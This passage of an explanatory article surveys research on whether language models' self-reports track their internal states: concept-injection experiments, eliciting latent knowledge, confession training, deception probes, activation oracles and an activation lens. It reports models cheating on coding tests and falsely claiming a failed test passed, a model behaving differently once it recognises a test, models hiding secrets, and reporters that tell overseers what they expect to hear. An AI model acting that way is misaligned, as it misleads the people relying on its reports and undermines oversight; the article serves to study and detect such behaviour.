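Removing the representation altogether could cause a different problem. Sofroniew and colleagues worry that a model without negative emotion concepts might fail to respond to situations that deserve concern. Something similar happened to Qwen when Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues doubled the strength at which they subtracted "task going badly". Qwen stopped cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly wrote that the test had passed, even right after a message that it had failed. The same model succeeded in all 20 runs on a version of the task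 that it could solve honestly, so an ordinary coding test wouldn't have revealed the fault.

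## Asking a model about its own internal state

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, March 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, added 36 and 59. The network ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the sum, and the other produced the last digit, using a learned association between numbers ending in 6 and 9 and a sum ending in 5. A sum in the low nineties that ends in 5 must be 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method: "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1" (quoted in the blog post *Sabrina Hossenfelder looks at Claude 3.5 Haiku*, 2025).

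A self-report is what a model says about its own state or reasoning. Outsiders usually have nothing to check one against, but here the researchers had traced the calculation. The model gave the right answer and described a valid method that involves carrying a 1, but the network had not carried a 1. A likely reason is that the model learned to add from sums in its training text and separately learned to explain addition from people's explanations in that text. Nothing in that training rewarded it for making the explanation match the calculation.

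The physicist Sabrina Hossenfelder concluded from the mismatch that the model lacks self-awareness, but one example is weak evidence for that. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people also give confident but mistaken accounts of why they did something. The false explanation also doesn't fit the definition of deception in the survey *AI Deception* (2025), which requires that the listener's false belief could benefit the system.

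### Inserting a concept and asking about it

To find out whether a model can ever report its internal state correctly, a researcher needs to know what that state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2025) therefore put a concept into the activations himself. He made a vector for a word such as "bread" much as Sofroniew and colleagues made their emotion vectors, but he used Claude's activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread" instead of its activations for stories.

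He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on some trials. He asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On injection trials, he started adding the vector just before the question and continued until the end of the reply. The prompt was the same on every trial, so the model couldn't tell from the wording whether a thought had been injected.

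A reply counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The order matters because steering a model towards "bread" makes it talk about bread, and it could then infer from its own output that something was odd.

With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. Injecting the vector about two-thirds of the way through the network was most effective, and abstract words such as "justice" and "betrayal" worked best. On 100 trials with no injection, none of the publicly released Claude models claimed to detect one, though this result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

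Suppose a model reports 20% of injections and never raises a false alarm, and half of all trials contain an injection. In 200 trials it gives 20 positive reports, all correct, and 180 negative ones, of which 80 are wrong. A positive report is therefore excellent evidence of an injection, but a negative one lowers the probability only from 50% to 44%, so "I don't notice anything unusual" provides very little reassurance.

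Lindsey checked whether the vectors simply made the model more likely to say "yes". He injected them while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model didn't say "yes" more often. He also tried a version that invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could naturally mention the injected concept without claiming an injection. The model still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials.

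The preamble explaining the experiment made a large difference. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 answered yes 42% of the time with an injection, but also gave false alarms 20% of the time without one. Only 2 of the 50 replies with an injection suggested real awareness of it. Users are more likely to ask a question like this than to explain concept injection first.

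### When is a report introspective?

Lindsey requires four things of an introspective report. It must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning it would change if the state it describes changed. This is the first condition of faithfulness. The state must influence the report inside the network, not through words the model has already written. Finally, the model must represent something about its own state, not just turn that state into words.

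The fourth requirement rules out an easy way to pass. Suppose a researcher steers a model towards the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about" and then produce "love" because steering has raised that word's score. The answer is accurate and grounded, but the model need not have represented anything about its own state. Asking whether it has an unexpected thought is a harder test, because raising the score of "love" doesn't by itself produce a "yes". Lindsey considers correct answers to this question indirect evidence that a model meets the fourth requirement, but says he hasn't demonstrated it directly.

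Another of his experiments shows how a grounded report can still be false. He showed Claude a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether Claude had meant to say it, Claude usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident. But if he injected the "bread" vector into the activations before the forced word, Claude more often said the word was intentional and made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the forced word had no similar effect.

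The model's answer to "did you mean to say that?" depended partly on what it had represented before the word appeared. This is useful because the answer wasn't based only on rereading the conversation. However, someone who could alter the model's activations could also make it claim that a word was intentional when it wasn't, and give a plausible explanation.

### Detecting that something is odd

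Opus 4.1 is now more than a year old, and outsiders can't alter its activations. Most follow-up research therefore uses open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Lederman and Mahowald repeated the test with 821 concepts on two of the largest (*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, 2026). Macar and colleagues studied smaller ones, including Google's Gemma 3 (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026).

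| Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | not given separately | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |

The Qwen and Llama figures use the best layer for each measure and exclude incoherent replies, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But all three open models were much better at reporting that something had happened than at naming it.

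When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time (3,542 of 4,733). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words, whatever the injected concept was. If the models had partial access to the concept, their mistakes should tend to resemble it, as "cake" resembles "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect an anomaly without reliable access to its content, and that correct names come mostly from the ordinary effect of steering on word choice.

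In one test, researchers changed the models' earlier reply from "Ok." to "Bread." before injecting the concept "bread". This helped the models name the concept much more than it helped them detect the injection, as one would expect if naming and detection depend on different mechanisms.

The controls also show a problem with taking such reports literally. At one effective setting, steered Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and it agreed in 16% of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate for the real question, so the injection result isn't only a tendency to say yes. But someone who heard only the claim about hands couldn't tell that steering had produced it.

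*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) examined what the models are detecting. In the original design, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a high score doesn't show which one the model detected. The paper added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some topic, but its activations were unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these as injected thoughts. Given "manipulation of the text" as a third answer, neither model could reliably distinguish altered text from altered activations.

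Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. A simple classifier given only the input text predicted the labels at least as well as the models did. The models might therefore have been predicting the labels from the text, as an outsider could.

They conclude that the evidence doesn't establish introspection in the strong sense of a model representing its own representations. A short program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew unusually large would often be right, but nobody would call it introspective.

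In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply that detecting an anomaly can count as introspection if the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it. For a listener, it matters more which state the report follows. "Something is unusual" may be a fairly faithful report from these models, but "Someone has tampered with my activations" is less faithful because an odd prompt can trigger it too.

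### When the answer doesn't use the information

Zou and colleagues gave three models a text with ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of the words or at none, and had the model pick a label or answer "none", so no second model had to judge free-form replies. Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, the models picked the right label in 54%, 44% and 66% of injection trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten labels. The researchers had selected concepts that worked well in earlier trials, so the models would probably do worse with other concepts.

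The choice of labels affected the model's answers. In trials without an injection, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" 70% of the time when the labels were the digits 0 to 9 in order, but only 13% of the time when the same digits were shuffled. In the other 87% of shuffled trials, it reported an injection that had not occurred. This fails the second condition of faithfulness, because changing the answer format changed the self-report even though the model's activations were free of any injection.

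Zou and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network responsible by examining attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. A small group, the "gate" heads, affects whether the model reports anything. Another one or two heads, the "router", help determine which position it reports. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their values from a run without an injection, the models more often answered "none", even though the router still carried the location.

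So a model can have the information needed for a correct report and still give a wrong one. Similarly, Lederman and Mahowald found that when the models denied detecting anything, the score for "yes" relative to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times its normal level in the middle layers, before later layers reduced it.

Training appears to set this default. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma, before it was trained to be an assistant, reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo, an open model with public snapshots from each stage of training, the ability to tell whether there was an injection first appeared after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies.

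They suspected that assistants also learn to deny having thoughts. When they removed the direction associated with refusing requests from Gemma's activations, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The model could therefore detect many more injections than it had been reporting.

Even background reading can change a model's answer about its internal state. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Llama 70B's accuracy at detecting injections fell from 75.2% to 37.9% after it received a document about introspection in language models. The same document raised a Qwen model's accuracy.

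### The diamond and the camera

Rewarding a model for true answers and penalising it for false ones may not train it to report its state honestly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, explain why in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses but doesn't report.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for its owners to follow. A part of the system called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people approve the sequences whose forecast videos look good. But a thief could swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look good. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering.

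The owners therefore add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple scenarios in which people can tell what happened. They hope that it will also answer correctly in complicated ones. Two very different reporters would pass this training:

direct translator: answer = the predictor's representation of the vault, put into words

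human simulator: answer = what a person would conclude from the video and the actions

If people understand every training scenario, both reporters give the same answers and receive the same score. Their answers differ only when the camera misleads people. If the diamond is gone but the video still shows it, the direct translator says the diamond is gone and the human simulator says it is there.

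Mistakes in the human labels make the problem worse. Suppose people label 1,000 scenarios and get 10 wrong. The direct translator matches 990 of the labels, while the human simulator matches all 1,000 because it reproduces the mistakes. Training would then favour the human simulator, which tells people what they already believe.

More cameras would help for a while, but the owners would be competing with a system that searches for plans whose videos look good. Another proposal is to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since the direct translator distinguishes situations that a person can't tell apart. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter earns the reward by varying its answers at random.

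Training may not produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that direct translation is the most natural solution, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening. But they want a method that works even in the worst case, and we can't tell from the score alone which reporter we have. Their example also treats the predictor as a tidy network of probabilities, which no real model is, though they doubt that a messier predictor would make it easier to train an honest reporter.

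### Training a voice to sound sincere

The same argument applies to a voice or face trained on people's judgments. Suppose raters hear an assistant's answers and mark them sincere or insincere, and training strengthens whatever gets more "sincere" marks. A voice that reflects the assistant's internal state and one that imitates what people expect sincerity to sound like could both score well.

The training problem is harder here than in the diamond vault example. The diamond's owners know the right answer in the simple scenarios, but raters who only listen to a model, as in the preference training of Qwen3.5-Omni's Talker, never learn its internal state.

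Training could even penalise a voice that faithfully reflects the model's confidence. Such a voice might sound assured on the 70 answers in 100 that the model is confident about, and hesitant on the other 30. If raters mark 80% of assured answers and 60% of hesitant ones as sincere, it gets 56 + 18 = 74 sincere ratings, while a voice that always sounds assured gets 80. This could happen without anyone at the company wanting a misleading voice. Showing the raters a measurement of the model's confidence would help, but only as far as the measurement was accurate.

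### Rewarding honesty separately

Giving a single score to a model's answer and its report about that answer can also discourage honest reports. If a model passes a programming test by cheating and then says so, the admission may lower its score, and training would then discourage the admission as well as the cheating.

In December 2025, OpenAI published a method called confessions, in which a model produces its ordinary answer and then a second output about that answer. The reward for the second output depends only on how honestly it describes the first. In principle, admitting a shortcut therefore does not reduce the model's reward.

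A person or program must still judge whether the confession is honest, so the vault problem recurs wherever the judge can't check. In Anthropic's coding experiment, Claude used a formula that worked only for evenly spaced numbers. A judge could read the code and see whether a confession disclosed this limitation, but couldn't use the code to check a confession that the model had been "desperate" or only 55% sure. That kind of confession could receive as much reward for sounding candid as for being accurate.

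Concept injection avoids part of this difficulty because researchers know which concept they inserted and can reward a correct report. The text is the same in injection trials and controls, so a person who saw only the text couldn't tell them apart. A reporter that imitates that person's conclusions can therefore do no better than chance. In this narrow setting, unlike in the vault example, training can favour a reporter that uses the internal state.

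Such training works well at the task it targets. Macar and colleagues trained a single added vector, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and detection rose by 75 percentage points on concepts outside the training set, with no increase in false alarms. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tested a model that other researchers had trained to report steering. On unfamiliar directions, the model had a sensitivity (d′) of 5.15, equivalent to catching 99.5% of injections with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. The viewer in the earlier deepfake example had a d′ of about 0.27.

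This skill may not extend to states that arise naturally. Singh and colleagues left specially trained models out of their tests because training may add a mechanism that works only for the task. A model could learn to spot the distinctive mark that an injection leaves and still answer every other question about itself with whatever people expect to hear. A model that accurately reports steering may also keep following it.

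Other researchers have trained models on states that are less artificial. In work that Lindsey describes, Plunkett and colleagues taught GPT-4o to make choices using randomly generated weights for different attributes. For example, a model might learn to give a flat's size three times as much weight as its light. The model could then state its weights fairly accurately without seeing its own choices, and further training made its reports more accurate. But Singh and colleagues note that it may have been recalling a stored fact about itself rather than observing a decision as it happened.

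### "I'm not sure"

Developers have a better way to train and test statements of confidence, because they can compare them with the answers. One common method is to have the model state a probability and penalise it by

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the model gets 70% of a certain kind of question right. Stating 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for stating 50% and 0.30 for claiming certainty. The lowest penalty goes to the accurate figure, and no rater has to judge whether the model sounds honest.

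Lindsey cites work in which researchers trained GPT-3, an early language model, to express its uncertainty in words. The model's stated confidence matched how often its answers were right, and still matched moderately well on different kinds of question.

A model can pass this test without examining its internal state. If it has learned that it usually gets questions about obscure medieval bishops wrong, it can say "I'm not sure" based on the topic alone, as an outsider could. Anthropic's researchers found that one Claude model appeared to use separate mechanisms to recognise a familiar name and to retrieve facts about that person. The model could therefore seem confident about a name it recognised and still get the facts wrong.

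The evidence is mixed on whether models can report on themselves more accurately than outside observers can. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But when Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, each model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. Kumaran and colleagues found that models store an evaluation of an answer just after producing it, which suggests that some confidence ratings draw on an internal signal.

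A caller asking about tablets only needs to know how often the assistant is right when it says "I'm not sure" and when it doesn't. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and says "I'm not sure" with 8 of the right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. Its answers are then right 44% of the time with the phrase (8 of 18) and 88% of the time without it (72 of 82). The phrase is therefore a good reason to check the label, whether the model produced it from an internal signal or from the topic.

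Those rates apply only to the version and kind of question tested. They would change if an operator told the assistant to avoid hedging, or to hedge every medical answer. Without published rates, a listener can reasonably treat "I'm not sure" as a prompt to check, but shouldn't assume an answer is safe because the assistant didn't say it. If the assistant adds a reason, such as "I'm confusing two similar drugs", the arithmetic example suggests treating that reason as a guess.

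### "I'm glad"

Christiano and colleagues chose the diamond partly because its location is an objective fact that people understand. There is no agreed fact of this kind about whether a model is glad when it says "I'm glad that worked", so no one can score such statements as correct or incorrect.

Researchers can ask the narrower question of whether the statement tracks a representation of gladness in the activations, such as one of Anthropic's emotion vectors. As with "love", strengthening the "happy" vector and waiting for the model to say "I'm glad" would be a poor test, because the vector makes happy words more likely in any sentence. A better experiment, adapted from Zou and colleagues, would keep the text fixed, strengthen one emotion, and ask the model to choose a shuffled label for it, with "none" as an option. Success would show that the model could report on an emotion concept in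 its activations, but not that it felt anything or that it uses this ability when it tells a customer that it is glad.

In some of Lindsey's successful trials, Claude also described an emotional reaction to the injected concept. Lindsey could verify that the model had detected an injection and named the concept correctly, but he couldn't verify the reaction, which may have been an embellishment. A listener who knew that the first part of such a reply was accurate might easily believe the rest.

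Macar and colleagues also trained models on replies that affirmed having thoughts and internal states, and the models then detected injections substantially more often. An assistant's usual answer to questions about its internal state therefore depends partly on which replies its developer preferred, so its denials, too, are little evidence either way, even though "I'm only a program and have no feelings" may be true.

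When an assistant says "I'm glad that worked", a listener can usually infer that it has processed the good news and replied appropriately. But the listener can't infer that the assistant will act as a glad person might, for instance by taking more care over the next request, unless someone has measured a link between such statements and the assistant's later behavior.

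## Expressions and gauges driven by measured internal state

Software can measure a quantity inside an AI system and use it to set a facial expression, a tone of voice or a dial, so engineers don't have to rely on the system's own account of its internal state. Roboticists have tried this with a number that learning robots already calculate, and interpretability researchers have tried it with a chatbot's activations.

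### A smile computed from a learning signal

In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, a number that its designers define. For each situation s it keeps a value, V(s), which estimates the total reward still to come. After each action, the software calculates the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The error measures how much better or worse things turned out than the robot had estimated.

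Suppose a robot is learning to fetch drinks. Its current situation has an estimated value of 5, the discount is 0.9, and the next step brings no reward. If the robot finds the kitchen door open, the new situation has a value of 8 and the error is 0.9 × 8 − 5 = +2.2. If the door is shut, the new value is 3 and the error is 0.9 × 3 − 5 = −2.3. The software then moves the estimate of 5 a little in the direction of the error, so a display driven by the error shows a quantity that affects what the robot does later.

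Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, proposes that all emotions, in people, animals and machines, are manifestations of such errors. A positive error is joy and a negative one is distress, so the robot would show joy at the open door and distress at the shut one. Hope and fear are errors that arise from imagining the future. He illustrates fear with a photograph of his wife holding his six-year-old son as the boy looks into a ravine. She was afraid because she could imagine the fall, but the boy wasn't afraid because he didn't look ahead.

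The theory leaves out some states that many psychologists count as emotions, such as surprise. But a robot's display can use the same mapping even if the theory is wrong about people. In *Towards Transparent Robot Learning through TDRL-based Emotional Expressions*, Broekens and Chetouani (2021) recommend the mapping to make learning robots easier to understand, and warn readers not to take labels such as "joy" literally.

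In one hypothetical example, a new household robot wanders around a bedroom. The owner can't tell whether it is exploring or lost, and keeps steering it back to the living room. If the robot earns reward for reducing its uncertainty, exploring the bedroom produces positive errors and it looks happy. Pulling it away produces negative errors and it looks distressed, so the owner learns to leave it alone.

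A neutral face would be harder to interpret, because it would mean only that outcomes match the robot's estimates. When Broekens and Chetouani had a software agent learn its way through a simulated maze, its prediction errors shrank as it learned the route, which they compare to the way people get used to a pleasure. But the errors also shrink for a robot that has settled on a bad route and correctly estimates its poor results, so a robot with a neutral face may still be failing at its task.

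### Choosing the signal

Designers have derived emotions from several quantities. The survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) sorts these designs into four groups, based on the value, the temporal-difference error, the average reward and the reward itself. In one value-based design, a positive value counts as hope and a negative one as fear.

Basing the expression on value rather than error can reverse it. At the shut door, the new situation has a value of 3, so the value-based robot shows hope while the error-based robot shows distress. Suppose the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, perhaps to represent the cost of electricity, and the task continues indefinitely. Once the robot has relearned its values, each value will be lower by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10.

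| Rewards | Old value | New value | Value-based face | Error-based face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 3 | Hope | Distress (−2.3) |
| 1 subtracted from each | −5 | −7 | Fear | Distress (−2.3) |

The robot ranks its options and behaves as before, but the value-based face has switched from hope to fear. The face still follows the value, but the zero point separating hope from fear depends on how the designer wrote the rewards. According to the survey, the temporal-difference error doesn't have this problem.

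The size of the error is still arbitrary, though. If the designer doubles every reward, every error doubles too, and a face that shows intensity will smile more broadly even though nothing else has changed. In unpublished work, Broekens avoided this by normalising the errors before showing them on a simple face. But normalising can also hide a real difference between a small reward and a large one.

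Broekens and Chetouani leave open which expression suits each signal. For example, showing a long run of negative errors as frustration might be clearer to a teacher than showing it as distress. The timing is also unsettled, because a natural-looking expression takes a moment to appear and fade, and the error may have changed sign by then.

### What human teachers noticed

Experiments on whether such expressions help people have had mixed results. In *The Role of Simulated Emotions in Reinforcement Learning* (Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens, 2023), 61 adults taught three colours to the small humanoid robot NAO. The teacher named a colour, the robot changed the colour of its eyes, and the teacher said whether the colour was right.

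For one group, the robot showed no emotion. For a second group, it struck a pose and said something like "Hooray" or "How unfortunate" whenever the error exceeded 0.2 in either direction. It also simulated the next step and showed hope or fear if the predicted error was large enough. For the third group, it did the same and also named the colour behind its hope or fear.

The expressions made no significant difference to how quickly the robot learned or how people taught it. After correction for the number of comparisons, the groups differed only in how novel they found the robot, rating it 3.69 on a five-point scale with expressions and 3.24 without. Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens conclude that in simple tasks such expressions "do not help nor hurt". That conclusion is a little strong, because a study with about 20 people per group could easily miss a moderate effect.

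Their explanation of the result is convincing, however. The teachers could already see whether the robot had picked the right colour. They had to teach it green even if it looked afraid of green, so its fear gave them no reason to act differently. They also controlled every step and never needed to intervene. An expression can follow the robot's state closely and still be useless to the person watching. Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens suggest testing harder tasks in which the robot acts by itself and a look of fear gives the teacher time to stop it.

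*Toward Robots' Behavioral Transparency of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (Matarese, Sciutti and colleagues, 2021) reports more encouraging results with the humanoid robot iCub. Teachers understood the learning process better when the robot responded expressively. Its movements revealed its internal state better than its facial expressions did, and its gaze was good at showing what it would do next. But people sometimes misinterpreted its actions when it used movement to show uncertainty. This may be because a glance has a visible target, whereas a hesitant reach could mean doubt, a change of plan or a faulty motor.

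In *Evaluation of a Humanoid Robot's Emotional Gestures for Transparent Interaction*, 28 people took part in an online rating of gestures meant to show a robot's internal status. Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens call the results inconclusive about transparency, and mention a later study that reported a slight improvement but proposed a larger trial.

### A chatbot's picture of its user

A chatbot's weights normally stay fixed during a conversation, so it has no learning error to display, but its activations can be measured. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a display beside the chat window that shows how the model represents the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a percentage for each. The model was LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open Meta model that is now several generations old.

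To build the probes, the team needed conversations with users whose characteristics they knew. They had language models invent 13,900 of them, each with a user of a specified kind, such as a man or an older adult. At the end of each conversation they added an unfinished sentence from the chatbot, "I think the gender of this user is", and recorded the activations at the last token. These form a list of 5,120 numbers, x. The probe then calculates

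p = σ(x · θ)

where θ is the direction that best separates, for example, male users from the rest, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. On invented conversations that the team had held back from training, the best probes were right between 94% of the time (for gender) and 98% (for age).

The dashboard's readings were less accurate with real people than with invented users. In a study with 19 participants, its readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns of conversation. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. Invented users may give more obvious clues about themselves, which could explain part of the drop.

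These percentages measure how well the dashboard matched the person, but a gauge of the model's internal state should match the model. When one man asked for outfit advice, the model suggested dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model had represented him as female. The reading was wrong about him but explained the model's suggestions. Chen and colleagues saw this kind of mismatch several times.

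Steering gives stronger evidence that the representations affect the answers. The team set opposite characteristics in the activations, such as high and low socioeconomic status, for 30 questions on each characteristic. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the settings in 93% to 100% of cases. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first offered direct flights, but it claimed there were none when status was set to low. Participants could make such changes with buttons on the dashboard. When one man lowered his status, the chatbot shortened his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days.

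Different directions worked best for reading the model and for steering it. Steering with the reading probes' directions succeeded in 80% to 93% of cases. The dashboard therefore uses one direction to read and another to steer, so a button that works well is only indirect evidence that the reading beside it is right.

Participants wanted to see the readings and rated that feature 6.11 out of 7 on average. Correct readings tended to increase their trust in the chatbot, but discovering stereotyped answers often reduced it. One woman got better answers after setting her gender to male and said this made her sad. Five participants found it uncomfortable to see the model's guesses about them, and seven worried about privacy. The group was small and highly educated, so other users might react differently.

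Chen and colleagues compare their prototype with early fuel gauges in cars, whose needles swung wildly as the car moved but could still show whether any fuel was left. A rough reading may be enough for a user who wants to know why a chatbot keeps suggesting dresses, but it would not be enough for deciding whether to trust a medical dose.

### Probes for deception

A warning light for dishonesty would be more valuable than a display of the user's age, but harder to build. One common method is to give a model contrasting instructions, such as to answer honestly and to deceive, and use a direction that separates the resulting activations as a probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that such probes can fail even in simple situations. They may respond to something that merely accompanies deception, or flag honest answers.

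The team measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Using a single probe for every kind of deception improved the AUC by only 0.032. Using the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108, but the team chose those probes after seeing the results. A company would need to know in advance which kind of deception to expect to get the same benefit, and tests on artificial data suggest that this knowledge would be enough.

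The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance. Natarajan and colleagues infer that the instructions capture an intention to deceive rather than particular subject matter. This also means that two companies using the same model and method could get warning lights that give different results because they worded the training instructions differently.

The number of false alarms a user sees depends on the score at which the light comes on and on how common deception is, and an AUC specifies neither. Suppose a probe catches 90% of deceptive answers and flags 5% of honest ones, and 1 answer in 100 is deceptive. Out of 10,000 answers, it flags 90 deceptive ones and 495 honest ones, so only about 15% of its warnings are correct. Such a probe could help an auditor choose which conversations to read. But a customer who saw a red light on one in twenty honest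 answers would probably learn to ignore it, or distrust the assistant for no good reason.

### Putting activations into words

Each probe measures one thing, chosen in advance. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations. An oracle starts as a copy of the model it examines. Its prompt contains several placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether the text expresses a positive sentiment. At each placeholder, the software adds a recorded activation, v, to the oracle's own activation, h:

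h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers. Dividing v by its length and multiplying by the length of h makes every recorded activation equally strong when it enters the oracle. The oracle can still detect which concepts are strong relative to the others, but not the overall size of the activation.

The training used about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others required the oracle to predict the words before or after the recorded activations.

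Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined a model's internals. In another, models followed an encoded instruction without revealing it, and the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The oracle also needed only one question, while the earlier methods used up to four steps. But it still usually missed the secret word, and an oracle's wrong answers can be as fluent as its right ones.

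An oracle may also base its answer on the topic of the text instead of the model's internal state. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone. Suppose someone asks an oracle whether a voice assistant was confident when it said "Take one tablet every eight hours". The oracle might recognize a dosing instruction and answer yes because people usually sound sure about doses. A model that had seen only the transcript could have made the same guess.

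Singh and colleagues found a similar problem with self-reports, when a classifier that saw only the text did as well as the models. To find out what an oracle is using, a researcher could keep the sentence fixed, steer the assistant's confidence up or down, and check whether the oracle's answer changes. The secret-word test is less open to this objection, because the models' replies didn't reveal the word.

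### Words a model is ready to say

Anthropic published another way of turning activations into words in July 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which looks for concepts that a model is ready to mention, whether or not it does so. The researchers make a small change to the activations in one layer and calculate how this would alter the last layer, both at the same position in the text and later. They average the effect over many positions and 1,000 texts to get a table of numbers, J. For a new activation, h, the lens calculates

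lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(Jh))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W converts last-layer activations into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The result is a ranked list of words that such an activation tends to make more likely, averaged over many contexts. Someone still has to interpret the list, but the lens doesn't use a second language model to write an answer, so it can't produce a plausible but made-up explanation as an oracle might.

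In one demonstration, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model only counted, but the lens picked up "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. In safety tests, words such as "panic", "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared in the readings even when the model's output didn't mention them. The same model cheated in a calm tone in the coding experiment, so the lens offers another way, besides emotion vectors, to look for what its text leaves out.

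During safety tests, the readings also sometimes contained "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised it was being tested. When the researchers removed those representations, previously hidden bad behaviour could emerge. The lens also picked up "secretly" and "trick" in a model whose training had made it prone to writing malicious code.

The basic version of the lens can only detect concepts that correspond to a single token. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they largely reflect the next word. The lens also doesn't capture most of the model's representations. The absence of "panic" from a reading is therefore weak evidence that nothing like panic is active. If the word does appear, it could refer to a character or the user, as the emotion vectors often did. Before using the word as an alarm, a developer would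 need to know how often it appears in readings from ordinary conversations where nothing is wrong.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the concepts the lens detects with the small part of human brain activity that people can describe and use in deliberate thought. The comparison is about what the representations do, and the full paper takes no position on whether the model has experiences.

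### Connecting a gauge to a voice

Chen and colleagues left voice and video versions of their dashboard to future work. XBot-Omni, the robot system described earlier, already sends activations to its face. Unlike a gauge, whose designer must first specify which internal state it shows, this system doesn't need anyone to specify which state a frown should represent.

For the tablet instructions, the state would be confidence. In one possible design, the Thinker writes the sentence, a probe estimates the chance that the dose is right, and software sets the Talker's voice to match, brisk at 99% and hesitant at 55%. The software might have to hold back the first word until the Thinker finished the sentence, because the confidence signal reported by Kumaran and colleagues forms only at that point. The operator would also have to give up some control, because an instruction to sound cheerful could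 override the hesitation.

The company would still choose what to reveal. It could make the voice warmer when confidence is high but leave it neutral when confidence is low. Every warm tone would then reflect a real measurement, but callers would never hear doubt, and they could learn something from the neutral tone only if they knew about the design.

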